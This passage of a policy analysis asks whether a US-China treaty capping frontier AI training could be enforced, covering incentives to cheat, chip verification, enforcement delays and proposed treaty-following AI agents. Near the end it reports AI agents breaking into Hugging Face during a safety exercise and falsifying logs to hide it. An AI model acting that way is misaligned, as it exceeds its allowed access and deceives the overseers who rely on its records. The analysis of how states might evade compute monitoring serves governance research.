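Whether this sacrifice is justified depends mostly on how dangerous advanced AI is. McBride and Thierer cite research suggesting that AI is unlikely to create new threats from weapons of mass destruction. If the danger is small, the United States would give up a great deal for little, even if China complied perfectly. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and that being first is no advantage if the winner cannot control what it builds. McBride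 and Thierer were writing in January 2025, when AI models were much weaker than at the end of 2026. Their evidence on present dangers is therefore out of date, but that does not show that the danger is as great as MIRI believes.

McBride and Thierer's objection to enforcement is stronger. They point out that nuclear weapons need scarce materials that are difficult to move, whereas the cost of training advanced AI is falling. Inspectors would need close access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would be reluctant to give. Countries also disagree about what "safe" AI means.

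MIRI answers that frontier training still takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. Counting operations also avoids much of the argument about what is safe, although members would have to settle that question before lifting the limits. Access remains a problem because, under the companion draft, a developer planning a monitored training run would have to submit all its training code and let inspectors see its data under supervision.

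Before the September 2026 talks, Chatham House published an assessment judging that China could not accept outside access to confidential models and training methods. It also judged that the United States had no incentive to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and thought that a lasting system might emerge only after a crisis. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development, but they too doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

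Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign their agreement, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. But they think waiting for a crisis is dangerous because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become able to cause a catastrophe. Once someone had trained such a model, states would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Meanwhile, more chips would spread to places inspectors might not find.

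Some safety researchers favour a much shorter pause, during which AI systems would do most of the research needed to make their successors safe. Scher and colleagues say this might work if a sufficiently cautious developer tried it, but they would not rely on it. The systems available early on might be too weak to solve the problem or not trustworthy enough to help.

Others could object that MIRI's halt is too permissive because it keeps the chips. If states dismantled them and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need ten years or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could still benefit from existing AI, so other members might have very little time to stop a country that decided to use its chips for a banned training run.

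## Whether the binding conditions would hold for frontier AI

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computation developers may use to train a model, and a later government of either country wanted to break the cap. No past agreement is similar enough to show what would happen. But each of the five binding conditions has held in some fields and failed in others, so we can ask which of those fields AI resembles.

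### What a violator could gain

Trade promises hold partly because a state gains little by breaking one. A shoe tariff helps shoemakers while it lasts, and its effects fade once the government lifts it. New START was similar, since a few extra warheads change little for a country that already has more than a thousand. A state might also gain little by slightly exceeding a cap on training computation, because a model trained with a tenth more computation than the cap allows would probably be only slightly better than its rivals.

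A large breach could be very different. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, they might produce far more capable successors within months or a couple of years. The first state to build such systems could use them to extend its lead. By the time the others had agreed on sanctions, it might be strong enough to ignore them.

This weakens the argument from repeated dealings, in which future losses outweigh a gain today. In the simple model of how membership binds a government, breaking a promise brought a one-time gain and a loss of at most 14, so the government kept its word when the gain was 10 and the other members were certain to respond. A lead that brought it 2 in every period forever would be worth 20 today at the same discount factor (δ = 0.9), so it would break its word even if it were certain to lose 14. If the lead also let it escape penalties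 after three periods, the benefits it lost would fall from 9 to about 2.4, as if the other members had forgiven it.

Nobody knows whether a lead would compound like this. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American policy institute, reads their letter as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating that research. These employees are well placed to judge, but the claim is still a forecast. Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computation slows AI research. If it slows research a lot, a violator with few unwatched chips would pull ahead slowly, however many automated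 researchers it had.

Others expect the temptation to be smaller, because a system that its builders could not control would endanger them too. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Suppose the government in the example puts the chance at 10 per cent and values such a disaster at −100. Its expected gain from the lead falls from 20 to 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. That is less than the 14 it would lose, so it keeps its word. With these invented numbers, it would do so at any probability of disaster above 5 per cent.

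Fear of the technology may not restrain a government, though. A successor government may believe that engineers have solved the problem, in which case the gain is 20 again. A government that expects its rival to build the system anyway faces the danger whether it complies or not, and may prefer to be first. Even a government terrified of superintelligence could want a model slightly better than the cap allows, which would give it an advantage at what it considers little risk. The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme even after the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak killed its own citizens.

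American and Chinese leaders do not yet behave as if fear outweighed ambition. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, President Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whom VOA quotes, says China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. There is less evidence on this condition than on the other four because it depends on a system nobody has built and on what future leaders will believe about that system.

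### What inspectors could see

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it easier to observe than a biological weapon. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that known chips are not used for anything prohibited.

Tracking new chips looks feasible because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory those processors need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that the supply chain may not stay this concentrated, because China is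 investing heavily in its own chip industry.

Finding existing chips is harder. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, and nobody could fully rule out that a state had hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

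The importance of a hidden site depends on where the cap is set. At full capacity, 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, where *A Narrow Path* would ban training outright. A low cap is therefore easy to break in secret, though breaking it might not gain the violator much by itself. A secret run that could overtake today's best models would need a site large enough that other countries would have a good chance of finding it, at least until better algorithms reduced the computation required.

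A violator might instead spread its chips over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* points out that a large network would need tens of thousands of locations, with technicians visiting each one. The organisers could never be sure that no technician would report it. This is a good argument against very large networks, but a weaker one against small networks run by a few loyal people.

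Most research in 2025 and 2026 has been on the remaining task, checking what known chips are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) and Ansari each reviewed the available methods. They divided the field differently but agreed that the simplest methods are the most ready.

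| Review | Usable now or soon | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Checks on pooled resources, and on shared chips if the supplier accepts some risk of misuse | Checks on rules about computation in data centres, which would take about five years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, national intelligence | Security features inside chips, and devices attached to them |
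| Ansari | Physical inspection, power monitoring, export controls | Meters built into chips, and mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model |

Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of the people-based methods is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

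Laboratory results are encouraging but preliminary. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into one processor. A monitor trained only on recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the intervals containing prohibited training, including training Kimpson had disguised, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. But it worked only if those recordings were sound, and the test covered only one chip running a small model, whereas a data centre may have 100,000 chips running many different jobs.

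Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, sound more optimistic than Harack and colleagues. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, given enough political will. Much of the disagreement depends on how crude the check may be. Inspectors can already visit a data centre, count its chips and set up cameras, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares with inspections under the START nuclear treaties. If they cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can insist that the owner switch them off. It is much easier to confirm that a chip is off than that it is doing only permitted work, so states could verify a halt that switches chips off sooner than one that lets some work continue.

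Progress in algorithms is the hardest thing to check. Scher cites a study which found that about half the innovations behind two well-known models took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He considers experiments that small effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth keeping. Few people can advance the frontier, and Scher guesses that if governments banned this research, the effort devoted to it would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If AI systems take over the research, inspectors will have fewer people to interview. They could monitor the AI systems much more closely than they could monitor people, but would struggle to find copies running on ordinary computers.

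Close checking also raises the transparency problem that has prevented many arms control agreements. An article in Lawfare suggests getting around it with methods that let one country run an agreed test on its secret data and prove the result to another without showing the data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes equipment that technicians could quickly add to existing data centres. The equipment would record traffic between chips, and each country would rerun samples of the work on computers it trusted to check that the other had described the work truthfully. This might overcome some of China's objections to inspection, but Cankaya presents the design in a working paper and invites other researchers to disagree with it.

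Even good equipment will leave some doubt about compliance. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to ban all nuclear tests because they could not agree how many inspections a year to allow. An article in War on the Rocks observes that each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, and did not come from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

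In their new dialogue, the United States and China have taken only small steps towards checking each other's AI work. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. IFP recommends that the American government also use the talks to prepare verification measures. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the planned incident-reporting channel, both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

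Detection is more promising for AI than it was for biological weapons. States can be fairly confident of detecting large data centres, but much less confident of detecting small sites and research.

### How much a delay would matter

A trade dispute can take more than a year and still be resolved successfully, because the tariff does its damage gradually and doesn't help the violator resist the ruling. A state that violated an AI treaty could use that year to gain a lead in AI that would help it resist a ruling.

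If a measure of capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a delay of t months. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that the length of the tasks the best AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every four months. With d = 4, task length grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, during a three-month delay and by 2³, or 8, during a twelve-month delay. At that rate, if the best systems could do a two-day job when the violation began, the best systems a year later could do a sixteen-day job.

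| Delay before others respond | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, the notice period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months, the notice period in MIRI's draft | 8 times | 2 times |
| 21 months, the life of the American steel tariffs of 2002 | 38 times | 3.4 times |

These figures are only an illustration. The four-month trend comes from unrestricted development, in which many companies shared ideas and bought more chips every year. AI would probably improve more slowly in a state working in secret with a fixed number of chips, so the table also shows a doubling time of twelve months. An AI system that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as useful or dangerous.

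The table may understate the seriousness of a violation in one respect. In an open race, a country six months behind the leader stays about six months behind if both keep the same pace. Under a halt, the other members stop advancing, so any progress the violator makes adds to its lead.

The delay includes the time it takes to notice the violation, agree that it happened and respond. Sensors could make noticing much faster, since Kimpson's monitor typically raised the alarm within seconds. They would do little to speed up the other two steps, which took years when Russia tested a banned missile and when Hungary broke EU rules. Members of an AI agreement could reduce this delay by deciding in advance what would follow a given violation, so that they did not have to negotiate while the violator kept working.

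### Who could punish the United States or China

No other country can easily punish either of them. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis once inspectors detect a violation. They leave the response to others, as does much of the research on verification. Yet arms control failed more often in responding to violations than in detecting them.

The United States and China can hurt each other economically, as their 2025 tariff fight showed. Force is a less believable threat, because an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war. The most credible punishment is for the other side to resume its own development, just as the United States responded to Russia's missile by leaving the INF Treaty. That threat may deter a government that fears a race, but it will not deter one that expects to win.

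American companies depend on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so those three governments could in principle seriously damage an American AI programme. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, as does the Netherlands through NATO, and the EU accepted American tariffs in 2025 partly because it worried about losing that protection. The three governments would probably not take a harder line over a training run than the EU took over tariffs.

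Smaller states are in a different position because most of them buy their chips abroad or rent computing power from foreign companies. The United States and China could cut off both if they acted together. Scher and colleagues also propose sanctions and visa bans. The nearest precedent is American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up their work towards nuclear weapons. North Korea shows that this method can fail when a government thinks its survival depends on the weapon, but North Korea could build its bomb without importing thousands of advanced chips.

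We can be fairly sure that the condition on punishment would hold for most countries if the United States and China agreed, but that it would be weak for those two countries themselves.

### Chips and AI access as membership benefits

Members of the European Union follow most of its rules partly because they would lose so much by leaving. An AI agreement would need to offer its own benefits, and the obvious candidates are advanced chips and access to the best AI systems.

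China might value chips highly. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but lack the computing power to keep up. The company competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in making this claim, but China's efforts to build its own chip industry suggest that the shortage is real. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, so it cannot threaten to cut off those sales. It would first have to offer China more chips and then make continued supply depend on compliance.

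Cutting off a country's chip supply punishes a breach more slowly than closing a market to its exports, which hurts at once, because the country keeps the chips it already has. Suppose a country receives 100,000 chips a year and each lasts five years, so it has 500,000 in use. If the other members stop deliveries after a breach, it still has 400,000 a year later and 300,000 the year after. By then it may have finished the training run that it broke the agreement for.

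Members could carry out the threat faster if they kept the chips outside the recipient's country and provided access over the internet, or shared finished AI systems the same way. They could then end access within a day. That would be a severe penalty for a government whose hospitals and tax offices run on foreign AI. But a government that expected this would hesitate to become so dependent, and large countries would probably insist on having their own systems.

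Recipients would also have to trust the suppliers to keep their commitments. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the law of AI agreements, lists obstacles to any such deal, including doubts about whether a leading state will keep sharing AI's benefits. A country gives up its own development now in return for benefits later, and by then it may be too far behind to object if the leader stops sharing them.

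The leverage could also shrink as China makes better chips and has less to lose from a cut in foreign supplies. Ansari reports a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation. A supply agreement might slow this down by giving China less reason to replace foreign chips, though a cautious government would keep investing in its own industry in case the supply stopped.

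Hungary's years under Orbán suggest that benefits that keep a state in an organisation may not make it obey the rules. If the only penalty in an AI agreement were cutting off all access, members would rarely impose it on an important partner for a moderate breach. They would need smaller penalties that they were willing to use, such as reducing a country's share of computing time.

### Who would defend the agreement at home

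Exporters often defend trade agreements at home, but AI companies have reason to want a cap removed because it stops them from selling better products. They are also the richest and best-informed group that the cap affects.

Some people inside these companies would take the other side. The 1,300 signatories of the July letter wanted the government to be able to slow research. Companies that had accepted the cap would also have reason to report a competitor that was breaking it, and governments could reward such reports. Scher suggests copying an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

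In the United States, Congress could turn the cap into a statute, which courts could then enforce against companies. If a president secretly ordered a company to break the cap, its lawyers might refuse and its staff might talk to journalists. These defences are weaker against open withdrawal from the treaty, which a president can probably order alone. Even then, if the statute remained in force, companies would have to obey it until Congress repealed it. Public opinion could also help protect the cap, but if voters divided along party lines over limits on AI, as they did over leaving the INF Treaty, one party would lose little by dropping the limits.

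China has fewer independent institutions that could hold its leaders to a promise. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators independent enough to shut down projects and dissolve companies. In China, regulators and courts answer to the Communist Party. The state can stop a powerful company quickly when China's leaders want to, as it did in 2020 when regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, two days before trading was due to start. But if the leaders wanted a company to exceed the cap, no regulator could be expected to object.

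An agreement could also fail in China without the central government deciding to break it. Local officials gain prestige and tax revenue from successful companies, so a city might protect its leading AI laboratory from inspectors. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions and interfered with monitoring equipment. Compliance improved after the central government bypassed local officials and sent its own inspection teams. Company boards might not help much either, since they often lack the independence to challenge management. An AI agreement would therefore need both central and foreign inspectors rather than relying on local paperwork.

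China's civil nuclear industry offers a more hopeful precedent. Its regulators are part of the government, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some of its plants, and the system has worked well by most accounts. Foreign governments need a Chinese regulator to be competent and open to checking, and it can be both without being politically independent. However, these inspections do not restrict China's nuclear weapons, so they do not show whether China's leaders would accept limits on something they consider vital.

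The domestic condition would probably hold in part in the United States, and in China only as long as the leadership wanted it to. An American government is more likely than China's to face resistance at home if it breaks an agreement, but voters can elect a president who campaigned against the agreement. China's leadership changes less often, which could make its policy steadier, but hardly anyone in the country could stop the leaders if they changed their minds.

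### Slow or costly exit

Notice periods in trade and at the International Criminal Court gave governments time to reconsider before they lost or gave up anything hard to recover. In AI, a departing state could use that time to hire researchers, order equipment and plan its first large training run for the day the notice ran out. A long notice period still helps if the state has to stay under inspection throughout, because the other members can watch these preparations and make their own.

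A state that leaves a treaty needs time to rebuild any weapons it gave up, such as Finland's landmines. A cap on AI training wouldn't require states to destroy anything, so data centre owners could switch from permitted work to training above the cap almost immediately. MIRI's rule that a departing state must first give up its large chip clusters would help only if the other members already had physical control of them.

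Neither country's law would do much to delay its government's withdrawal. The American president has the power described above, and China's constitution gives the decision to end a treaty to a committee of its legislature, which follows the Party leadership. The main harms to a country that left would therefore be lost access to chips and AI, and the race that would follow. As things stand, a country could leave a cap on training quickly, with uncertain harm to itself, so this condition would fail unless negotiators designed the agreement to meet it.

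### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a new kind of commitment for states that use AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) for work such as logistics, intelligence and military planning. Developers would build these agents to obey their government's instructions unless this would breach a specified treaty. If this proved technically and legally feasible, the treaty would partly enforce itself, because the agents a government needed for a violation would refuse to help.

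The proposal is meant to address several of the weaknesses described above. Inspectors might not need to watch everything a government did with its agents if they could confirm that the agents had the constraint. Agents could also prevent breaches that no leader had ordered, such as a local official's attempt to help a favoured company. A new government would inherit the agents, and if much of the state's work depended on agents that would not break the treaty, replacing them could be slow and expensive, which is the effect lock-in is supposed to have.

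All of this depends on the state leaving the constraint in place. The government that deploys the agents normally controls the computers they run on, so it could retrain them or use others that lacked the constraint. An agent's refusal would therefore be less secure than that of a soldier, whose conscience the government did not install and cannot edit. The state's commitment to the treaty would depend on a promise not to change the software, which other states would also have to verify. They would need to know that the agents they had examined were the ones in use and that no others existed, which again raises the problem of checking what chips are doing.

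States could make the constraint harder to remove by sharing control of it. Ansari describes a proposal in which certain training runs would need approval from several governments, and a similar rule might cover changes to treaty-following agents. Nobody has worked out such a design in detail, and a military would take a large risk by letting foreign governments block changes to its systems.

The agents would also have to behave as their designers intended. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Nobody had built those agents to follow a treaty, but the episode suggests that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will obey much simpler limits. Interpreting a treaty correctly is harder still, because governments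 often leave the wording vague on purpose. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses having agents apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or creating special bodies to settle disputes, and acknowledges that serious technical, legal and political obstacles remain.

The idea looks most useful against accidental breaches and disobedient subordinates. It could also slow a government that wanted to cheat, and replacing its agents might give other states some warning. It would not stop a determined government that kept full control of its computers.
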